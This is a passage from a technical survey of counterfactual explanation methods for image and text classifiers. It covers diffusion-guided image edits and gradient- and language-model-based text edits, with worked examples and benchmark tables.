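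Normalizing flows avoid the loss of detail. A flow is a generator made entirely of reversible steps, so every image has exactly one code, and decoding that code returns the same image. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski et al., 2024) uses flows this way. The search works as before, with the gradient passing through the flow to the code. But a reversible network can't make the code smaller than the image, so a colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels has a code of 120,000 numbers. The network's design is also limited because every layer has to be reversible.

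### Guiding a diffusion model

Most recent methods use a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from images. Training mixes each photograph x with random noise ε:

xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise level t rises, and the network learns to predict ε from xₜ. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. For a counterfactual, the method adds only part of the noise to the factual, so that the general layout survives, and guides the denoising towards the target class:

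1. Add noise to the factual up to a chosen level.
2. Predict the noise in the current image, and use the prediction to estimate the clean image: x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − a) · predicted noise) / √a.
3. Run the classifier on x̂, and compute the direction that raises the target class's probability without moving x̂ too far from the factual.
4. Remove a little noise, and shift the result in that direction.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

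For example, suppose a is 0.64 and a pixel has a value of 0.5. If the random noise for that pixel is 0.3, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the network predicts noise of 0.2, the estimate of the clean pixel is (0.58 − 0.6 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.575. Step 2 is necessary because most classifiers were trained only on clean images, so their gradients on noisy ones are unreliable.

Step 4 draws the next image from a bell curve with this average:

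μ + Σ · ∇[C₁ · log p(y′ | x̂) − C₂ · d(x, x̂)]

μ is the average that the diffusion model would have used without guidance, and Σ is its variance. The gradient is taken with respect to the noisy image xₜ. C₁ and C₂ weight the classifier and the distance, much as λ does in the 2017 search. Because step 4 also adds a little fresh noise, repeated runs give different counterfactuals for the same photograph.

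### The methods of 2022 and 2023

The early methods differ mainly in how they get a clean image for the classifier. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) introduced DiME in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* and describe it as the first use of diffusion models for counterfactuals. At every step, DiME runs the diffusion model separately, without guidance, to remove all the remaining noise, then computes the gradient on the clean image.

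DiME fully denoises the image before computing each gradient, which gives the classifier a good image but takes a lot of computation. It starts at noise level 60 out of 200, so it makes up to 60 denoising steps to get the first gradient, then 59, then 58, and so on, about 1,800 in total. If the class doesn't flip, it restarts up to twice, each time with a larger weight on the classifier. Backpropagating through the whole chain would take too much memory, so Jeanneret and colleagues approximate the gradient. Since the noisy image is √a times a clean one plus noise, they divide the clean image's gradient by √a and apply it to the noisy image.

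*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) introduces DVCE, which estimates the clean image with a single prediction, as in step 2 above, and backpropagates through that prediction. DVCE starts halfway through a 200-step process. It also scales the gradients of the classifier and the distance to the same length before weighting them, so the same two weights work for different photographs and classifiers.

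This didn't prevent adversarial examples. With an ordinary classifier, DVCE raised the probability of "weevil" to 0.99 for a photograph of a ladybird, with hardly any visible change. Augustin and colleagues therefore added a second, robust classifier. At each step, DVCE takes the robust classifier's gradient and, if necessary, rotates it to within a fixed angle of the ordinary classifier's gradient. As long as that angle is below 90°, a small enough step still raises the ordinary classifier's score.

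The robust classifier still has considerable influence after the rotation. If the rotated step is at 60° to the ordinary classifier's gradient, a step of length 1 moves 0.5 along that gradient and 0.87 at right angles to it, in a direction set by the robust classifier. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the two classifiers' gradients for 100 images at 100 noise levels each, and found that it was more than 60° in 97.73% of cases. These measurements strongly support the paper's conclusion that DVCE's changes cannot be attributed to the ordinary classifier alone.

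Its own method, LDCE, replaces the robust classifier with a diffusion model that can generate a requested class. LDCE works on the compressed codes of an autoencoder, so each step takes much less computation. It compares the diffusion model's direction towards the target class with the gradient of the classifier being explained, and sets that gradient to zero where the two disagree too strongly. The diffusion model can therefore block changes that the classifier's gradient would make.

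*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (ACE) starts from an adversarial attack instead. It noises and denoises each candidate image before classifying it, then backpropagates the gradient through all these steps to the candidate's pixels. Denoising erases fine noise, so only changes that survive it can affect the classifier. ACE then selects the regions that changed most and, in a second stage, uses the diffusion model again to blend them into the original image. This keeps the rest of the image intact, but backpropagating through so many steps needs a lot of memory, and the regions are fixed once the second stage begins.

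### What the usual measures miss

Researchers in this area mostly report the same few measures, often on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes such as "smiling" and "young". One is the flip rate, also called validity, which is the share of counterfactuals that change the classifier's decision, so an adversarial example counts as a success.

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, use a stricter flip rate. They train a second classifier from scratch to imitate the one under study, and count a counterfactual only if both classifiers give it the target label. An adversarial change that depends on the exact weights of one network is unlikely to change the other's prediction. They tested a blond-hair classifier trained on photographs in which hair colour almost always matched gender. By this measure, ACE succeeded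 for 26.5% of the photographs, DiME for 20% and FastDiME (a faster version of DiME) for 12%. In other tests, on smiles, the ordinary flip rates of these methods are mostly 95% or more.

The gap is large, but the two results come from different classifiers, and some failures on the strict measure may be cases where the original classifier's decision never flipped. A change that affects only the original classifier still reveals something about that classifier, so the test is more useful for detecting unrecognisable changes than for determining whether an explanation is true.

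Researchers usually measure realism with FID (Fréchet Inception Distance). An image network converts two sets of images into lists of features, and FID compares the averages and spread of those features. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Lower is better, and identical sets score zero. This is a problem for evaluating counterfactuals, because a method that changes nothing gets a perfect score.

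A variant called sFID reduces this bias by splitting the photographs into two halves, making counterfactuals from one half and comparing them with the unedited photographs in the other. On high-resolution faces, MaskDiME, a newer method that leaves most pixels unchanged, had an FID 86% lower than DiME's but an sFID only 35% lower. The real improvement is probably somewhere in between, since even two sets of unedited photographs would differ a little.

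Another measure uses a separate network to count how many attributes changed. If the goal was to add a smile, for example, the person shouldn't also look older. Jeanneret and colleagues argue that this count gives a false sense of accuracy, because the network learned from the same photographs as the classifier. Many attributes go together in those photographs, so the network may report a change in one attribute because another one changed. They propose the correlation difference, which compares the changes in other attributes with how those attributes are related in the data.

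The two measures can rank methods in opposite orders. For smiles on high-resolution faces, DiME changes 2.63 attributes on average with a correlation difference of 1.82, while MaskDiME changes 1.41 with a difference of 2.67. A strictly local edit breaks the usual links between attributes that a broad edit preserves. Neither measure shows which attributes the classifier uses. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *MaskDiME* that no dataset records the correct counterfactual for a classifier, so none of these measures can check an explanation directly.

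### Faster and more local edits

MaskDiME, from February 2026, addresses both DiME's slowness and its tendency to change the whole picture. Like the earlier FastDiME, it replaces the separate denoising runs with a single prediction of the clean image. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), which describes FastDiME, criticises DiME for running a whole diffusion process at every step. But a single prediction is a poorer image than a full run produces, and its gradients are less reliable.

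Guo and colleagues compensate by strengthening the guidance and restricting where it applies. At each step, MaskDiME ranks the pixels by the size of the classifier's gradient and keeps the top 5% for smiles, or 10% for most other tasks. These pixels and a small margin around them form a mask, and guided denoising continues inside it. Outside the mask, the method restores the factual image, with noise added to match the current step. A second, smaller mask limits where the clean estimate given to the classifier can differ from the factual image. Both masks can move during denoising, for example as a mouth opens.

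They tested these parts on smiles in CelebA:

| Version | FID (lower is better) | Attributes changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 3.17 | 3.72 | 97.2% |
| Single prediction, no mask | 95.76 | 6.15 | 55.2% |
| Same, guidance 8 times as strong | 15.94 | 5.71 | 100% |
| Same, with a fixed mask | 4.21 | 2.98 | 99.7% |
| Same, with moving masks of equal size | 0.71 | 2.66 | 100% |
| Full MaskDiME | 0.71 | 2.78 | 100% |

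The single prediction isn't enough by itself. Stronger guidance makes the class flip, and the moving mask repairs most of the damage to the picture. The last addition, making one of the masks smaller, doesn't improve any of these three measures, but it shifts the classifier's output further towards the target. MaskDiME was more than 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME, and used about a tenth of ACE's memory. Its counterfactuals are much less varied than DiME's, but Guo and colleagues attribute much of DiME's variety to irrelevant changes in the background.

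*FiRe*, from August 2026, changes the denoising process itself. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that early, noisy steps allow large changes that are hard to confine to one part of the image, while later steps are easier to control but may not allow a large enough change. FiRe therefore stays at one noise level, a mixture of 60% image and 40% noise. It uses a newer kind of generator that predicts a good clean image in a single pass. FiRe sends the classifier's gradient back through this generator to the noisy mixture and adjusts the mixture up to 15 times.

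Adding more noise flips more decisions but makes the images less realistic. With 20% noise, only 87.3% of decisions flipped. With 80%, 99.9% flipped, but the FID (lower is better) was 12.6 instead of 1.98, because the generator had to generate more of the picture.

FiRe also makes its steps smaller as the target class becomes more likely, and stops once the target's probability reaches 0.85. Without early stopping, the flip rate was the same, but the FID rose to 3.47 and the number of changed attributes rose from 1.22 to 1.42. So some of the extra changes in other methods probably come from continuing after the decision has flipped. Like MaskDiME, FiRe uses masks based on the classifier's gradient, but its mask for the noisy mixture keeps every region it has selected before, so a half-finished smile doesn't disappear when the gradient moves elsewhere.

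FiRe was about three times as fast as MaskDiME and made 1,000 counterfactuals in just over six minutes. That time doesn't include training the new generator, which took 8.5 to 20.4 hours per dataset on four graphics processors. FiRe was also used to edit chest X-rays until a classifier no longer detected a pacemaker. It succeeded every time, with smaller pixel changes than the five other methods. A classifier trained to find disease can use a pacemaker as a shortcut, so removing one cleanly is useful for testing.

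### When the classifier and the generator disagree

*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) works on an autoencoder's compressed codes, as LDCE does. Its generator uses flow matching, which trains a network to give the direction and speed, v, that lead from noise to a real image. The classifier's gradient gives another direction, u, towards the target class. *CLEAR* found that u and v often oppose each other.

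When they do, CLEAR splits u into a part that lies along v and a part at right angles to it, and weakens only the part along v:

new u = u⊥ + (1 − β) · u∥, where β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5, kept between 0 and 1

If the angle between the two directions is 90° or less, β is 0 and u doesn't change. At about 104°, the cosine is −0.25, so CLEAR removes half of the opposing part. At 120° or more, CLEAR removes the whole opposing part. Across five tasks, CLEAR kept between 83% and 89% of the opposing part on average.

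| Treatment of the opposing part | FID | Attributes changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all of it | 4.47 | 2.16 | 99.7% |
| Remove all of it | 3.66 | 1.63 | 95.6% |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 1.30 | 99.6% |

Removing every disagreement between the classifier and the generator makes more searches fail, so some decisions can't be flipped without information in the opposing part. Conflicts became weaker but more frequent towards the end, although Zeng and colleagues had expected the classifier and the generator to agree more as the image approached the target class.

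In methods that use compressed codes, decoding slightly changes the whole picture, including parts that the search never touched. To address this, CLEAR restricts the guidance to a region that it finds with Grad-CAM, the heat-map method described earlier, and copies the factual's pixels back everywhere else. Without the copying, the FID rises from 2.18 to 3.52.

The table below compares the methods on smiles in high-resolution photographs of faces.

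| Method | FID | sFID | Attributes changed | Correlation difference | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 2.63 | 1.82 | 97.0% |
| ACE | 3.21 | 20.2 | 1.56 | 2.61 | 95.0% |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 18.1 | 1.41 | 2.67 | 99.4% |
| FiRe | 1.98 | 17.9 | 1.22 | 2.58 | 99.9% |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 17.4 | 1.30 | 2.28 | 99.6% |

The three newest methods come from the same group at the Technical University of Denmark, and the differences between them are small. CLEAR was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME. However, this test used larger images than FiRe's speed test, and neither paper compares FiRe with CLEAR directly.

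Turning a brown horse into a zebra is much harder than adding a smile, which requires only a small, local change. The older methods did badly on three such pairs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. DiME never flipped the classifier's decision, and FastDiME flipped it for at most 20% of images. MaskDiME and CLEAR each flipped it for at least 99.7%. But RCSB, an earlier method that edits a fixed region, produced the most realistic images on all three pairs. Its FID for horses and zebras was 8.0, compared with 24.3 for CLEAR.

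### Using named concepts, or no gradient at all

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) gives the user more control over what changes. Its method, C-VCE, builds a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" and "young", into the diffusion model. The user switches a concept on or off, and the model denoises the image accordingly. A classifier's gradient determines only where the image may change. Outside that region, C-VCE pulls the image back towards the original.

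For smiles, C-VCE needed about 31% less pixel change than a compressed-code version of DVCE. An automatic face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's images, compared with 3.8% for the DVCE version. C-VCE flipped the classifier's prediction slightly less often, at 97.9% compared with 99.8%. At high strength, the DVCE version produced glowing white teeth.

Oueslati and colleagues then tried to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in CelebA. The DVCE version flipped the classifier's decision in 75% of cases, often by adding unconvincing facial hair. C-VCE flipped it in only 1.3% and mostly left the face unchanged. They present this as respect for the data, but a method that doesn't produce a bearded woman can't show how the classifier responds to one. The DVCE version's images are more informative here, despite looking worse, because they show that the classifier accepts this combination.

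LeapFactual, by Cao and colleagues (2025), also uses flow matching, but it works with any classifier because it doesn't need the classifier's gradient. This addresses the problem of access to the classifier rather than realism. DiDAE, by Bender and Morik, also avoids gradient search. It changes one component of an image's code at a time and decodes the result, producing about 12 faces per second, whereas DiME takes more than a minute for one. To choose the size of the change, DiDAE first trains a simple linear copy of the classifier, so the counterfactual may not change the original classifier's decision. On the blond-hair classifier, DiDAE passed the two-classifier test for 42% of photographs. That is better than DiME or ACE but well below the 92% for SCE, a slow method that smooths the classifier's gradient.

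### Which changes did the classifier need?

The main objection to all these methods is that a generator also makes the other changes that usually accompany the intended one, whether or not the classifier uses them. When Oueslati and colleagues used C-VCE to change pictures of women into pictures of men, it kept long hair but removed make-up. They attribute this to correlations in the training data. The pictures provide no evidence that the classifier relies on make-up, though a viewer would naturally conclude that it does.

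A generator can also hide features that the classifier uses. The method in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this deliberately. It separates features that cause the label from those that merely accompany it, and penalises changes to the latter. In their traffic sign example, Qiao and colleagues consider changing the sign's message more informative than changing its shape. They acknowledge that the classifier may rely on the accompanying features. Those features matter most to a developer looking for shortcuts, so this design is better suited to showing people what a stop sign is than to testing whether a classifier relies on the right features.

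One response is to use a generator trained without class labels. Augustin and colleagues chose such a diffusion model for DVCE so that only the classifier being explained could introduce features of the target class, though in practice many come from the robust classifier that DVCE also uses. Training without labels prevents the generator from producing a typical zebra from the class label alone. But the generator has still learned that smiles occur with raised cheeks, and it tends to add one when the other is present.

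Masks address this problem more directly. If the method copies every pixel outside the mask from the factual image, no misleading changes can appear there. MaskDiME and FiRe place their masks where the classifier's gradient is largest, so the location of the change depends on the classifier. The generator still determines what the new content inside the mask looks like. Zeng and colleagues note that copying pixels guarantees an unchanged background but doesn't show that CLEAR chose the right region. Guo and colleagues add that when there are many classes, noisy gradients can put MaskDiME's mask in the wrong place.

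The most convincing reply is to undo the changes and see which ones the classifier's new label depends on. *DocVCE* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2025) does this for classifiers of scanned documents. After a diffusion search has produced a valid counterfactual, the method divides the image into quarters and restores each quarter to the original. If the classifier still gives the target label with nearly the same confidence, the quarter stays restored. If not, the method puts the change back, splits that quarter into smaller patches and tries again, down to patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

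In one search, a diffusion model turned a letter into a memo by changing the title, header and signature. Restoring the original patches showed that the new header was enough. Across three classifiers on a large collection of business documents, this step removed between 73% and 77% of the total pixel change, and every successful counterfactual kept its target label. The classifiers' average confidence fell from at least 97.6% to between 89.6% and 93.5%. Without this step, the explanations would have included the removed changes, even though they were unnecessary for the decision.

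A restored patch may still matter to the classifier, in which case the explanation leaves out a feature that the classifier uses. For example, if either a new header or a missing signature would be enough to make the document a memo, the method restores whichever it tests first, because the other change is enough to keep the document a memo. Saifullah and colleagues also expect restoring patches to work less well on natural photographs, which lack the clear separation between text and blank paper. A restored square in the middle of a face would probably leave visible edges, and the classifier might respond to those instead.

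## How can gradients edit text, which is made of separate words?

A gradient search changes an input in small steps, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. It can't make a word in a film review slightly more negative, because it can only keep a word such as "good" or replace it with another.

A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. After this lookup, the model only does arithmetic with usable slopes, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of the output with respect to every embedding. But the lookup table only has embeddings for actual tokens, with none in between. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) points out that an embedding can be multiplied by 0.25, but a token can't.

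### Between two words

Suppose a classifier labels "this was a good movie" positive, and the target output is "negative". Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but these have two:

| Word | Embedding |
|---|---|
| good | (1, 0) |
| bad | (−1, 0.5) |
| Tuesday | (−1.5, 1.5) |

Suppose also that the gradient of the "negative" score with respect to the embedding of "good" is (−2, 1). Lowering the embedding's first number raises the score twice as fast as raising its second number.

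Moving by 0.2 times the gradient leads to (0.6, 0.2), where there is no word. The nearest word is still "good", so rounding to it undoes the step. A step of 0.5 times the gradient leads to (0, 0.5), where the nearest word is "bad", and a step of 1.2 times the gradient leads to (−1.4, 1.2), where the nearest word is "Tuesday". The explanation therefore depends on the step length, and the classifier's output for the rounded word may differ from its output at the point before rounding.

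*Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of rounding. The method picks the word with the largest gradient and adjusts its embedding until the classifier's scores resemble its scores for training texts of the target class. If the target's probability is still below 0.9, the method adds another word. Finally, it replaces each adjusted embedding with the nearest real word. In a theatre review, this sensibly turned "best" into "dreadful". But it also turned "The film is awful" into "The film is truly", which is a valid counterfactual because the classifier labelled it positive, though hardly anyone would recognise the change as a reason for that label.

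### Scoring every replacement

HotFlip avoids the gaps between words by considering only whole replacements. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, designed it to attack classifiers with adversarial examples, but the same search can look for a counterfactual. It estimates how much each replacement would raise the target's score:

estimated change = (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

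The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For "bad", the difference from "good" is (−2, 0.5), so the estimate is (−2)(−2) + (0.5)(1) = 4.5. For "Tuesday", the difference is (−2.5, 1.5) and the estimate is 6.5. HotFlip would therefore choose "Tuesday" over "bad", producing "this was a Tuesday movie". The formula has no term for grammar or meaning, so a nonsensical replacement can easily get the best score.

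Ebrahimi and colleagues write the formula differently, using one-hot vectors. A token's one-hot vector has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the token's own entry and 0 in the rest. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes the entry for "good" from 1 to 0 and the entry for "bad" from 0 to 1, so the estimate is the slope for "bad" minus the slope for "good". Here those slopes are 2.5 and −2, so the estimate is again 4.5. The two versions are equivalent because the slope for a token's entry is its embedding multiplied by the gradient.

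The method's main advantage is speed. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 60-token text has about 1.8 million possible single replacements. Testing each one would take a separate run of the classifier, but one forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all of them. When one replacement isn't enough, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial edits, adds another replacement to each, and recomputes the gradient after every change.

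The estimates assume that the slopes at "good" stay the same up to the new word, which may be far away. Suppose the real score also contains the term −2 × (second number)². At "good", the second number is 0, so this term has zero slope and the gradient is still (−2, 1). But the term reduces the real gain from "bad" to 4 and the gain from "Tuesday" to 2. Running the classifier on both words would therefore rank "bad" first, although the estimates rank it second. As with FOCUS, a final check can reject invalid edits but can't recover a better edit that the search has already dropped.

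The original experiments mostly changed single characters. Turning "mood" into "mooP" in a news story changed a classifier's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. On average, HotFlip had to change about 4% of a story's characters to fool this classifier. The changes had little effect on people, whose median accuracy at sorting the stories fell from 87.5% to 85.7%. These changes are similar to the invisible changes to photographs, except that people can see them.

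When replacing whole words, Ebrahimi and colleagues had to restrict the search, because changing "good" to "bad" should change the label and so doesn't count as an attack. They allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. This left 41 successful attacks, on 2% of the film reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a negative review fooled the classifier.

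Changing "good" to "bad" is the kind of edit an explanation should show, so it doesn't need these restrictions. It still needs a way to avoid replacements like "Tuesday".

### Letting a language model propose the words

*Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (Pope and Fern, 2021) introduces CLOSS, which first moves the embeddings freely, then uses a language model to turn the result into words. CLOSS explains classifiers built on BERT (2018) or RoBERTa (2019), two language models that learned by filling in missing words.

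The first stage minimises

CE(M(E′), y′) + Σ |e′ⱼ − eⱼ|

E′ is the full set of adjusted embeddings, M is the classifier, and CE (cross-entropy) measures how far M's output is from the target y′. The second term adds up the changes to the embeddings. Like the Manhattan distance in the 2017 search, it favours changing a few embeddings and leaving the rest unchanged.

CLOSS collects candidate tokens during the gradient steps instead of rounding the final embeddings to the nearest words. At each of 30 steps, it passes the current embeddings through the classifier's main layers and then through a final layer that scores every token in the vocabulary for every position. These scores depend on the whole sentence, so they favour words that fit the context. CLOSS then adds the highest-scoring new token for each position to a list, which gives 30 candidates per position. Training a classifier changes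 its main layers, so Pope and Fern also retrained the final layer to match, using the texts they wanted to explain.

The second stage estimates how useful each candidate is in combination with others. CLOSS first uses the gradient to select the most influential positions, up to 15% of the text. It then fills half of these positions with random candidates, runs the classifier, and repeats this about 300 times. A candidate's value, a simplified Shapley value, is

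average gain of the sets that include it − average gain of the sets that don't

In one review, CLOSS changed "Excellent documentary" to "Very pathetic". Suppose making both replacements raises the target's score by 0.6, while combining either with a third replacement raises it by only 0.1. The sets with "pathetic" raise the score by 0.35 on average and the set without it raises the score by 0.1, so the value of "pathetic" is the difference, 0.25. "Very" also gets 0.25, and the third replacement gets −0.5. A search that tested one word at a time might have rejected "Very", which isn't negative by itself.

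In the last stage, a beam search combines the candidates with the highest values. It ranks each partial edit by the target's score minus the share of tokens changed, and stops at the first edit that flips the label.

Pope and Fern tested this on 1,000 film reviews of at most 100 words and allowed at most 15% of the tokens to change. The table shows the results for a RoBERTa classifier. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to another language model, GPT-2, so a lower value usually means more natural writing.

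| Method | Failed to flip the label | Tokens changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 4.2% | 3.1% | 72.4 |
| CLOSS without adjusted embeddings | 7.3% | 3.3% | 63.3 |
| CLOSS without Shapley values | 9.4% | 5.7% | 84.5 |
| HotFlip, original settings | 37.0% | 6.5% | 145 |
| HotFlip, tuned | 7.1% | 5.1% | 122 |
| BERT-Attack, without its usual constraints | 6.3% | 4.4% | 78.2 |

The reviews averaged 57 words, so CLOSS typically changed about two tokens. Pope and Fern were fairly generous to HotFlip in the comparison, widening its beam from 10 to 100 and making it try more varied positions. On a second task, deciding whether a passage answers a question, tuned HotFlip failed less often than CLOSS (3.4% versus 5.1%), though its text was again less natural.

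The gradient contributes less than the gap between CLOSS and HotFlip suggests. BERT-Attack doesn't use gradients, but on this classifier it came close to CLOSS on all three measures. On a BERT classifier it did much worse, with 22.2% failures against 4.1% for CLOSS. Without adjusted embeddings, CLOSS failed more often but produced more natural text. In that version, the language model proposes replacements from the original review, and the gradient only selects which positions to change.

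Most of the failures also occurred because the search was too narrow. When Pope and Fern raised the number of candidates per position from 30 to 300, the failure rate for RoBERTa fell from 4.2% to 0.4%.

### Using the gradient only to choose where to edit

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) uses the gradient only to select which words to remove. A second language model then generates the replacements. This model is a version of T5, which was trained to fill blanks of any length.

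Ross and colleagues first train the editor:

1. They compute the gradient of a label's score with respect to every token's embedding. A token's importance is the sum of the absolute values of its slopes.
2. They blank out the most important tokens, between 20% and 55% of the text.
3. They write the label in front of the text and train the editor to restore the missing words.

The editor thus learns which words go with "positive" and which with "negative". To explain a positive review, MiCE blanks out its most important words and puts "negative" in front. The editor suggests 15 ways to fill the blanks, and the classifier checks each one. MiCE uses a binary search to find how much to blank out. If an edit flips the label, it tries a smaller share of the words, and otherwise a larger one. If nothing works, it continues from the three most promising edits, for up to three rounds.

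In one of MiCE's reading-comprehension examples, a classifier is asked how Ann and her children will travel to a friend's house. It answered "by train", because the friend offers in a letter to meet them at the train station. The edit depends on the target answer, so to get "on foot", MiCE changed the letter to say that the friend would meet them at Ann's home and go on foot.

To test the gradient's role, Ross and colleagues also trained editors on randomly chosen blanks:

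| Task | Labels flipped, gradient | Labels flipped, random | Words changed, gradient | Words changed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 100% | 17.3% | 25.7% |
| Newsgroup topics | 99.2% | 96.8% | 26.1% | 37.8% |
| Reading comprehension | 91.5% | 79.9% | 33.1% | 44.0% |

Using gradients to choose which words to blank out helped on every task, especially the hardest one, but giving the editor the new label during editing mattered even more. Without the label, the editor changed 32.7% of the words in film reviews, up from 17.3%. Much of MiCE's success therefore comes from what the editor has learned about each label.

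The random version concerns how the editor was trained, so it doesn't directly test the choice of where to edit. *TIGTEC* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2023) tested that choice more directly, using a method that replaces one word at a time. The method changed 9.4% of the text on average when it chose words at random, and 4.2% when it chose them by attention, a measure of how strongly the classifier's last layer draws on each token. Finding the important words helps, but the importance scores don't have to come from a gradient.

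MiCE is slow, taking about 15 seconds per review. After the first round, each round requires 180 runs of the classifier but only three backward passes, so MiCE spends nearly all of that time writing and testing edits. *CREST* (2023), which proposes an alternative, adds that searching directly for the smallest edit can make the text less fluent and the flips less reliable.

### Steering a text generator

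*Generate Your Counterfactuals* (Madaan, Padhi and colleagues, 2020) introduces GYC, a method that uses gradients to influence text as GPT-2 writes it. GPT-2 writes one token at a time and stores intermediate numbers about the preceding text. GYC uses the gradient to adjust these numbers and leaves GPT-2's weights unchanged. The classifier receives the resulting text as an ordinary input, just as it receives an image produced from a generator's adjusted code.

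GYC builds on PPLM, an earlier method for steering GPT-2 towards a topic or sentiment. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) explains that such methods don't produce counterfactuals by themselves, because they write a text of the requested kind without starting from a given text. GYC therefore first adjusts the stored numbers until GPT-2 reproduces the original sentence, working from left to right because trying to reproduce every word at once got stuck. Then it cuts the weight on reproducing the sentence from 1 to 0.02 and starts to reward a higher score for the target class and more varied word choice.

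The classifier has to score the sentence while GPT-2 has only assigned probabilities to the possible words. GYC uses a relaxation: it gives the classifier the average of the word embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. If GPT-2 gives "bad" a probability of 0.6 and "good" 0.4, the classifier receives (−0.2, 0.3). No word has this embedding, but GYC uses it only to compute the gradient. At the end, GPT-2 picks actual words. For classifiers without a usable gradient, GYC can instead generate several texts and make the ones with higher scores more likely.

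On reviews from Yelp, a site for rating businesses, 70% of GYC's texts had a different label from the original. Replacing one random word with BERT's suggestion changed the label only 11% of the time. GYC's best edits are very natural, such as "I am very pleased with the service" in place of "I am very disappointed with the service". Others lose the subject entirely, such as "I have this dish" in place of "I have a great experience here".

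It is unclear which model these texts explain, because the gradient comes from one classifier and the check for label flips uses another. Madaan and colleagues needed a steering classifier with the same vocabulary as GPT-2, so they trained a small one that averages the embeddings and ignores word order. They counted label flips with XLNet, a much larger language model. Using two models is acceptable for generating test cases, which was their main aim, but an explanation of XLNet should use XLNet's gradient. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) examines more generally which model to use for checking label flips.

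### How the methods compare

Bhan and colleagues ran several methods on the same 1,000 short film reviews that Pope and Fern had used, but with a smaller classifier. MiCE flipped 99.6% of the labels and changed 18.0% of the text. CLOSS flipped 97.3% and changed only 2.3%. Their own method, TIGTEC, flipped 98.2%, changed 4.2% and produced more natural text than either. It uses attention to choose the words and a BERT-type model to replace them, so it involves no gradients. However, they had tuned TIGTEC's settings on film reviews, which gave it an advantage.

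*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares HotFlip and CLOSS with methods that rely almost entirely on a language model. One of these, Polyjuice, is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of original and edited sentences. Another, FIZLE, prompts a general-purpose model, in this case GPT-4-Turbo. The simple version requests a counterfactual directly, and the guided version requests the important words first. The classifiers were BERT models, one for sentences from film reviews and one for the question-answering task. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the text is unchanged.

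| Method | Reviews: flipped | Reviews: similarity | Reviews: perplexity | Questions: flipped | Questions: similarity | Questions: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, simple | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

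McAleese and Keane conclude that methods with access to gradients are better at flipping the label, while language models write more natural text. They suggest that on the question task, researchers may not always be able to tell which tokens matter without the classifier's gradients.

The results favour gradients less than this suggests. The test used the version of CLOSS without adjusted embeddings, in which gradients only select positions. HotFlip relies on gradients far more, yet it flipped fewer reviews than either version of FIZLE. A simpler explanation is that CLOSS tests hundreds of edits on the classifier and stops when one works, whereas FIZLE wrote its edit without any feedback from the classifier. It would have been fairer to give GPT-4-Turbo several attempts, with the classifier's result after each one. GPT-4-Turbo is also far behind current models, so its scores are a poor guide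 to how they would perform.

Later work has mostly moved towards prompting. *Truth or Twist?* treats FIZLE and a similar method, FLARE, as the state of the art. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) describes ZeroCF, which uses a feature-importance method to find the important words and then has a language model rewrite the text around them. MiCE's division of the work has therefore survived, although the importance scores needn't come from gradients. (Researchers also ask language models to write counterfactuals for their own answers, as in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025).)

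### What the editor adds

In MiCE, a valid edit can contain many changes that reflect the editor's training. One newsgroup post discussed the history of Shea Stadium, a baseball ground in New York, and the edit's target was the "alt" class, which contains posts about atheism. The editor changed the New York Giants to the "New York Football Atheists", replaced other names throughout the post with "Atheists", and added a remark about God and Christ. The classifier's label did change, but it seems unlikely that all of these edits were necessary. The editor had learned what "alt" posts are about, and it had many blanks to fill.

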